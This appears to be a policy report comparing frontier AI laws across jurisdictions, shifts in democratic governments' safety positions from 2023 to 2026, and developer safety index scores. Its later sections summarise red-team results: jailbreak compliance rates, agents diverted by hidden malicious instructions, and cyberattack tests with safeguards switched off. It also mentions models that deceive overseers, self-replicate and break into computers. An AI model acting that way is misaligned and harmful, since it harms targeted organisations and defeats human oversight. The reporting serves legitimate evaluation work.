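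South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation and fine it if it disobeys, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

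### How strong the penalties are

The maximum penalties differ enough to matter. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum of 3% is $300 million. A first violation in California, New York or Illinois would cost the same company at most $1 million, and disobeying an order in South Korea about $20,000. American penalties can add up over several violations, but it would take 300 violations in California to match the European maximum. A frontier developer might regard $1 million as a minor business cost, so the effect of the state laws probably depends more on publicity, lawsuits and employees who report problems than on the fines.

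Only the EU and South Korea give officials a specific power to act against a dangerous frontier model, and both powers are limited. The European Commission can have a model removed from the EU market, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't let it stop a training run in California. The Korean ministry can act only against a violation of the law. New York and Illinois don't approve models, but they forbid large developers to operate without filing a statement. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Lau and colleagues mention a proposal from a group of American business leaders to let the government halt the release of catastrophically risky models, a power no federal AI law provides today.

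### How far each law reaches

Under Article 2, the EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and offers it under its own name. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations, together with the ability to produce language, images or video, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. A download, an app or paid access over the internet can all count. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the duties on systemic risk also apply.

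A provider outside the EU has one additional duty, to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The representative keeps the documents and answers the Commission's questions. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but a company with no European offices or bank accounts could still refuse to pay a fine. The Commission's strongest threat would then be the loss of the company's European customers.

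The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on a product reaching the market. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal work, as long as the work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. That exception is hard to apply to AI research. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a model that the company later sells in Europe, the regulator and the company could disagree about whether it was essential to the product or only a research tool. This matters because some of the worst loss-of-control scenarios begin inside the developer, before release.

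The American state laws are better on this point. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it sells the model. Its framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and it must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

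The state laws' reach beyond state borders is less clear. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, so it might cover a model developed partly by one research team in Manhattan. California's law doesn't specify where it applies, and the state's courts usually presume that state laws don't apply to conduct entirely outside California. A foreign company that sells a model to Californians would probably have to publish a report on it, but California is much less likely to be able to make that company report on models it uses only in its own offices abroad. No court has settled these questions.

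A company can also withhold a model from a market. In 2024 Meta refused to license some of its Llama models that could read images to people and companies based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Its main dispute was about data protection, but a developer could do the same to avoid the AI Act. The EU would then lose the model and most of its power over the developer, while a pandemic or large cyberattack that the model made possible could still reach Europe. Withholding a model means giving up revenue from a market of about 450 million people, so the threat is most credible for a product that would earn little there or a model that the company wants mainly for its own research.

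A company can't always keep a model out of the EU. If it publishes the weights but clearly excludes the EU, a European business might still download the model and build it into a product. Under the Commission's guidelines, that business then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. It may not know how the model was trained, which would make several of those duties very hard to meet.

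These laws offer little protection against a government that uses a frontier model for repression or to seize power. The EU and South Korea exclude AI that is only for national defence or security. The three state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The laws therefore mainly address misuse by private actors and loss of control.

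### The same model from San Francisco, Paris and Tokyo

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and had $10 billion in revenue last year. It sells the model in the EU, the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all its researchers work at its headquarters. The table shows what its main duties would be in early 2027 if it were based in San Francisco, Paris or Tokyo, assuming the model meets South Korea's further conditions.

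| Duty | San Francisco | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and report incidents under the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish a framework and report incidents in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File a statement in Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework and model report in California | Yes | Probably | Probably |
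| Report to California on risks from internal use | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers under SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Manage risks under South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the government under Japan's AI law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the duties are the same in all three cities. The Paris company saves a little by not having to appoint an EU representative. Its staff also have European whistleblower protection, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Japan's weak rules do not exempt the Tokyo company from foreign ones. Enforcement may be the largest practical difference, since French courts can reach the Paris company's offices and bank accounts directly, while the Commission might have to rely on access to the EU market to pressure the other two.

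The differences are larger if the company never releases the model and uses it only for its own research. The San Francisco company would still have to include the model in its framework, send California its assessments of the risks from internal use and report critical incidents. The Paris company would have few duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models if the internal-use exception applied. The Tokyo company would have only the general duty to cooperate with the Japanese government. The San Francisco company would therefore have the most specific safety duties of the three, even though the United States has no federal AI safety law.

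Even that difference depends more on where a company does its work than on where its managers are based. If the San Francisco company moved its chief executive and legal seat to Paris but kept its researchers in California, SB 53 would very probably still apply to the models they trained there.

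## How democratic governments changed their position after 2023

In 2023, many democratic governments agreed on a joint statement about the dangers of advanced AI. By 2025, most of them were talking less about safety and more about growth. In 2026, several began to talk about the dangers again, though mainly about cyberattacks. Their laws diverged even though their language changed more or less together. The EU and some American states added duties for developers, while the US federal government removed some and Britain postponed its promised law.

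### Four summits

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration recognises that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It covers both deliberate misuse and models that do not follow human intentions. The governments agreed to study the risks together and to base their policies on those risks, but accepted that their approaches might differ.

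A smaller group discussed model testing on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, as participants, and China is not among them. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. All the countries except Singapore were democracies.

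Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement in Seoul, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. It was the most specific text of the four summits. The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, although neither is a democracy.

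The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mainly about investment and the benefits of AI. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. China signed it. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal enough with national security, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Britain's refusal is weak evidence that it had lost interest in the dangers of AI, since the statement had little on that subject.

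Nearly everyone signed the summit declaration in New Delhi a year later, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The full text, published in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its paragraph on "secure and trusted" AI supports voluntary measures led by industry. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and Telangana Today (2026) later reported a total of 91.

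More governments signed the summit declarations as the commitments became weaker, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of concern about AI. The hosts also had different aims. Britain wanted to discuss extreme risks, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have more access to AI. Some of the change between 2023 and 2026 may therefore reflect which host wrote the first draft.

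### The G7

The G7 allows a fairer comparison because its members are always the same seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, talks called the Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that much of the code deals with risk, including testing for biological threats and for models that can replicate themselves. In 2024 the G7 addressed both risks and benefits.

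In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Most of it was about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI. The main problems it raised were pressure on electricity grids and the danger that poorer countries would be left out. The G7 (2025) still called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI and planned to build on the Hiroshima process, though mainly to make small businesses confident enough to use AI.

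### What the renamed institutes test

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change".

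Kyle's claim seems to have held for the most serious risks. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Britain narrowed the institute's remit, but the topics it removed were those least related to catastrophic risks.

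The American change went further. The Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI kept testing models, though many people had expected it to stop working on safety. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. It had already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

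The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none. These versions make it easier to see what a model can do if someone gets around its protections. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the testing as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include loss of control, although a test of hacking skill measures an ability that a model might need to escape.

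Outsiders know less about what happens after a bad evaluation result. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any restrictions it might impose. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported that CAISI's new director replaced a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days in the job.

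### Kraus's case that democracies were retreating

Kraus, who had worked for an American group that campaigned for AI regulation, made the fullest argument that these changes were part of one pattern. In August 2025 he wrote that liberal democracies had moved from concern about AI's risks to an almost exclusive focus on its benefits. Besides the summits, the G7 and the institutes, he pointed to security meetings. AI companies had pledged at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit the use of AI to deceive voters, but nobody replaced the pledge when it expired. In 2025 NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some extra risk to do so.

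Kraus found a similar change in domestic policy. The US Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws, and Colorado's governor, who had signed a major AI law in 2024, now supported a moratorium. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for the EU to pause the rollout of its AI Act. Britain kept delaying its AI bill.

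Kraus acknowledged several exceptions. American states were still passing AI laws, including 18 in California, and standards bodies were still writing guidance on testing. Britain had signed an agreement with Canada's safety institute and held its first AI dialogue with China. Several governments also supported the International AI Safety Report. He considered these examples "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

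Kraus's evidence is stronger on diplomacy than on law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect nine days before his article appeared, and the US Senate had already rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. South Korea also moved towards regulation with its first general AI law, even if it did not go as far as Europe. Kraus counted that law as a sign of retreat because some commentators thought it friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

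The argument also conflates several concerns. A government can drop its work on fake election content or biased algorithms and still pay scientists to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, which is roughly what Britain did. For someone worried mainly about loss of control, the American decision in January 2025 to end mandatory reporting mattered much more than the small change in Britain.

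### What changed in 2026

The G7 leaders returned briefly to the risks of advanced AI at Evian, France, in June 2026. They adopted nine statements, none of them specifically about AI. One paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. It also asks the G7's cyber experts to share more information because of recent advances in frontier models. The paragraph doesn't mention loss of control.

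French President Emmanuel Macron went further at the end of the summit. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) called for better regulation of frontier models to keep them out of the hands of authoritarian regimes or people who threaten cybersecurity. He said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies could set common standards, with a ministers' meeting planned for September. This approach differed from Bletchley's, where China had been part of the discussion.

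At Evian, the leaders were interested in access to frontier AI as well as its safety. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American systems, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Five days before the session, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the company shut them down worldwide. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members more afraid of depending on the United States.

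Financial and security agencies took similar positions. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury set out steps for financial companies to prepare for AI-related cyber risks, according to BIS, the international bank for central banks. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline was months rather than years.

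The US federal government changed course too, though less than it first intended. Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which required testing and reporting by AI developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, 2026). In May 2026 he postponed signing his own order on advanced models. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he worried the draft "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. He signed a weaker, voluntary version in June.

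The binding laws that New York and Illinois passed in 2026 are the clearest evidence against a general retreat. In several incidents that summer, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. The British parliamentary committee's call for a general AI law and the White House Accord both came afterwards, but it isn't clear how much the incidents influenced either.

Kraus was largely right about the diplomacy of 2025 and about the US federal government. But in 2026 officials in several democracies began to treat advanced AI as a security problem, which he did not predict. They have mostly responded with testing, information sharing and voluntary agreements.

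### France before and after Mistral

France is the best case for studying why a democracy changes its position, because it did so under the same president. In 2022, the French government proposed that the AI Act cover general-purpose models. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In a joint paper, the three governments supported voluntary self-regulation and argued that it would help European companies compete.

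In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a new Paris company, Mistral AI, had raised €105 million in June 2023. One of Mistral's co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's digital affairs minister until about the time of France's original proposal. He warned that high compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

The wish to protect a national company fits the timing of the French reversal much better than Trump or ChatGPT does. The reversal came a year before Trump's second election, so he can't have caused it. ChatGPT alone doesn't explain its direction, because the same technology led Britain to organise a summit on extreme risks. Kraus's evidence is circumstantial, though. Macron had supported start-ups since 2017, and a government could decide that a rule was too strict without a particular company in mind.

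French behaviour at Bletchley also shows how little a declaration can reveal about a government's position on regulation. France endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm, and both France and Mistral took part in the session on testing, but around the same time France was opposing binding rules in Brussels. It failed to block them, and the AI Act now covers Mistral's models.

Macron's 2026 call for regulation may have had the same motive as his government's position in 2023, although the two seem to contradict each other. The frontier models he wanted to regulate were mostly American, and he wanted Europeans to have access to them. A rule limited to the most capable systems might have little effect on Mistral.

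### Pressure from Washington and from companies

The change of administration explains much of what happened in the United States and gave other governments reasons to be cautious. Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and foreign rules for American companies at the Paris summit. The same month, Trump signed an order that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and other measures he considered unfair to those companies. Kraus adds that the administration lobbied against the implementation of the AI Act.

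It is harder to show that the threats worked. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models and can now enforce them. Canada's bill died two weeks before Trump took office. Trade pressure may have encouraged Britain to delay its law, but Kraus doesn't identify any government that reversed a decision because of that pressure.

Companies also lobby governments that face no foreign pressure. Trump reportedly postponed his executive order after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Such lobbying is hard to separate from a government's own wish to help a national company. In France, for example, O asked for something Macron already had reasons to want.

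### What best predicts a government's position

Regime type is the weakest predictor of a government's position on AI safety. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration, two Gulf monarchies signed the most specific text at Seoul, and Russia signed in New Delhi. The sharpest disagreements have been between democracies. The decline of American democracy in V-Dem's data comes too late to explain the change in US federal policy, because Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first month back in office.

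The table tests the other two candidates, the party in power and a developer at home, against seven decisions.

| Government | What it did | Does the party in power explain it? | Does a developer at home explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2022–2023 | Supported binding rules for general-purpose models, then opposed them | No, it had the same president | Yes, Mistral started in between |
| Italy, 2023 | Opposed the same rules | Unclear | No, it had no comparable company |
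| California, 2024–2025 | Vetoed a strong bill, then passed a weaker law | No, it had the same governor | Partly, as its developers opposed the first bill but did not prevent a law |
| United States, 2025 | Ended mandatory testing and reporting | Yes | No, the leading developers were already there |
| United States, 2026 | Expanded voluntary testing | No, it had the same president | No, it had the same developers |
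| United Kingdom, 2024–2026 | Promised binding rules, then delayed them | No, Labour did both | Unclear, as DeepMind has an American owner |
| Japan, 2025 | Passed a law with almost no enforceable duties | Unclear | No, it had no frontier developer |

A change of governing party explains the largest reversal, that of the US federal government, but little elsewhere. Whether a country has its own AI developer explains other governments' positions somewhat better. This explanation fits France and the EU as a whole, which has the strictest rules and no frontier company. It also fits South Korea, which regulates AI and has no frontier developer. But Canada and Japan have no frontier developer either and impose almost no obligations, while California has several and regulates them.

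Extending the theory to governments that merely hope for a leading developer might account for Italy, Canada and Japan, but it would also cover South Korea and nearly every other rich democracy, including those that chose to regulate. Having a developer at home probably gives a government a reason to resist a particular rule, especially one that would cost that company more than its foreign rivals, but it's a poor guide to how seriously the government takes the danger.

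## Whether developers' safety practice follows their country

If a country shaped how carefully its AI companies work, companies from the same country should be similarly careful. The best evidence on this is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

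The table also shows each company's position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | Headquarters | Published safety framework | EU code of practice | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Signed | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Signed | 2.28 |
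| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, with an American owner | Yes | Signed by Google | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | Not signed | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | No | Not signed | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | No | Signed | 0.33 |

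Four of the five American-owned companies that the Future of Life Institute graded on safety scored higher than every Chinese one. The institute still concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe received a failing grade. That is a weak argument, since countries can each have one failing company and still differ a lot on average.

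### How much of the variation is between countries

A standard calculation divides the variation in the scores into a part between countries and a part within them. The total variation is the sum of each company's squared distance from the average of all nine. The part between countries is the same sum with each company's score replaced by its country's average. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the share of the variation that lies between countries, which would be 0% if every country had the same average and 100% if companies from the same country always had the same score.

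The nine scores average 1.274. Google DeepMind counts as American here because of its owner.

| Country | Companies | Average score | Variation between countries | Variation within the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1.784 | 5 × (1.784 − 1.274)² = 1.30 | 2.57 |
| China | 3 | 0.740 | 3 × (0.740 − 1.274)² = 0.86 | 0.11 |
| France | 1 | 0.330 | 1 × (0.330 − 1.274)² = 0.89 | 0 |
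| Total | 9 | 1.274 | 3.05 | 2.68 |

The two parts add up to 5.72 before rounding, so the share between countries is 3.05 ÷ 5.72, or 53%. Groups this small differ by chance, and the share would average 25% if the companies' countries were shuffled at random. Of the 504 ways to divide nine companies into groups of five, three and one, 37 (7%) give a share at least as large as the real one. This is some evidence, though not strong, that companies from the same country resemble each other.

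Comparing democracies with China gives a weaker result. If Mistral is grouped with the American companies, the democratic average is 1.54, the Chinese average is still 0.74, and the share falls to 22%. Three companies picked at random from the nine would score as low as the Chinese ones about 12% of the time.

Nearly all the variation within countries is among the American companies. Anthropic's and xAI's scores are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The three Chinese companies' scores are much closer together.

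A single company can change the result a lot. Without xAI, the share between countries would be 80%, and without Mistral it would be 43%. Mistral has an outsized effect because it is the only French company, so everything unusual about it is attributed to France. Counting DeepMind as British makes little difference.

Companies also move up and down the ranking without changing country. The Independent reported that the Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the December 2025 edition. By July 2026, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, below two of the Chinese companies, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth.

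### What the index rewards

The overall score does not show the large differences between the six areas. The table repeats the calculation for each area, converting letters into numbers in the same way.

| Area | American average | Chinese average | Mistral | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | 76% |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0 | 75% |
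| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0 | 47% |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0 | 25% |

Country matters most in risk assessment and safety frameworks, where a company earns credit mainly for what it publishes about its tests and plans. It matters least in current harms, which includes benchmark results, safeguards and past incidents. Country explains no more of the variation in scores there than chance would on average, and when Mistral is included, the average score for companies in democracies (1.23) is slightly below the average for Chinese companies. Alibaba did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected. xAI failed in this area after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

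The current harms grades could make Chinese companies look safer than they are. Incidents become public through journalists and lawsuits, which probably expose more about American companies than about Chinese ones. American products also have many users who live in countries where they can sue.

In most of the other areas, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In its information-sharing area, companies earn credit for signing the EU code, reporting to a G7 scheme and answering the institute's own survey, and a company that sells mainly in China has little reason to do the first two. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

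The institute tried to correct for different disclosure norms by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect this regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. If so, being based in China raised their scores.

The effect of a developer's capability is harder to separate from the effect of its country. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated in April 2026 that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI, the American testing centre.) A company with a less capable model has less reason to pay for trials that test whether it helps people build biological weapons. Some of the gap in risk assessment may therefore close as Chinese models improve, but nine companies are too few to show how much.

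Other ratings offer only a limited check on the index. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025), a project that scored companies on how they prepare for extreme risks, gave Anthropic 27%, DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Three American companies therefore scored much closer to DeepSeek than to Anthropic. But the index draws on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks, also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's frameworks area, so agreement among the three ratings partly reflects the same judgements.

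### Frameworks, signatures and pledges

All five American-owned companies have published a safety framework, and none of the Chinese companies has. California law requires large developers to publish one, which probably explains part of this difference. But the frameworks vary a lot in quality. The index's reviewers found that xAI doesn't specify in its framework who makes decisions, which leaves its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders override its safety advisory group.

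American companies disagreed most openly over the EU code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI decided to sign only the safety and security chapter, and not those on transparency and copyright (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign, and that the US administration criticised the Commission and accused it of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the large American developers signed anyway, so they don't simply take their government's side on AI rules.

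None of the main Chinese developers had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that had not signed. This is the clearest case of companies from one country acting alike, but the reason may be that they earn little in Europe.

Mistral is the best test of whether strict law at home produces a careful company, and so far it suggests that it does not. Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the index. It had no published framework, and the reviewers said its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

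That reply is partly right, because a developer can't watch for misuse of a model that runs on someone else's computer. It doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework, since Meta has also released open models and has one. But the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the next editions will be a fairer test of European law. Mistral may also have given the Commission documents that it has not made public.

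Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of the revised commitments make a company's restraint depend on what its competitors do. Competition for the same customers and researchers seems a more likely reason than a shared country for the four to loosen their pledges at about the same time.

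### Chinese research on frontier risk

Some Chinese organisations work on extreme risks, even though the country lacks published company frameworks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, and covers misuse and loss of control.

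The laboratory also tested models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception. It found that no model crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American and British evaluators study much the same dangers. Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover Chinese research and policy on the subject.

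The index grades companies, so it mostly doesn't cover work of this kind. One of its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Chinese companies could therefore draw on a good deal of expertise at home, but there is little public evidence of whether that expertise affects what they release.

### Censorship

People who call Chinese models unsafe often confuse three faults. Censorship means that a model avoids or distorts subjects because its developer or a government wants it to. Weak safeguards mean that it helps with harmful requests. Deception, in the sense that matters for loss of control, means that it misleads the people responsible for it about what it is doing. A model can have any of these faults without the others.

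Censorship is the practice that most clearly depends on a developer's country, because Chinese rules restrict how models may answer political questions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes tests by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models. When asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. It either refused to answer other politically sensitive questions or gave a version favourable to China.

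CTGT then trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. According to the new model's answer, the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", so the censorship had not carried over on that question. CTGT tested only one distilled model, built mainly for financial reasoning, and more censorship might carry over with different training data. The company also earns its income from customised models, although it says that those it sells don't use Chinese models.

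Political slant is broader than censorship, and it isn't limited to Chinese models. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2024) compared how favourably a range of models described thousands of political figures. Western and non-Western models differed on people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But Western models also differed from one another on subjects such as inequality and inclusion, and the same model's assessments could differ between Chinese and English. A developer's country seems to influence a model's politics without fully determining them.

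A model that denies a documented abuse is deceptive in the ordinary sense. But the developer intended or at least accepted that answer, so the model may be a tool of repression without any loss of control by the developer.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The American government has published the best-known tests of safeguards in Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. Given a common jailbreak prompt, designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a test for censorship, DeepSeek's models repeated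 four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

Those differences are too large to dismiss, but CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win the competition. Its summary of the results covers performance and cost, which are commercial matters, as well as adoption and security. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) shows how American politicians use such findings. It describes the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. This doesn't make CAISI's numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which models CAISI compares and under what conditions.

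Test conditions greatly affected the results in a later assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test as joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute, so a second government was involved, though an allied one. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the first part measured how far each model got towards a working attack using 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models scored 76.2% on average and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. The American models reached the most severe level of attack, which gives full control of the target, on 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never reached it.

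In the second part, the models had to break into a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, which was freely available, did not block any of this work. That is a serious finding about Kimi K3, but it doesn't show that American models would have refused more often, because the institutes had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Without those safeguards, the American models were more dangerous than Kimi K3, but their public versions have them switched on.

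### Open weights, cheating and hidden behaviour

Much of the apparent difference in safeguards between countries may come from how companies release their models. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, while the best-known American ones run on the developer's own computers, where the company can add filters and ban users. A fair test would compare open-weight models from both countries.

Gray Swan, an American AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares the safety of AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded against an open model from the American company Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3% within 15 attacks. Two American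 models were therefore at opposite ends of the range on this measure. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though it developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia.

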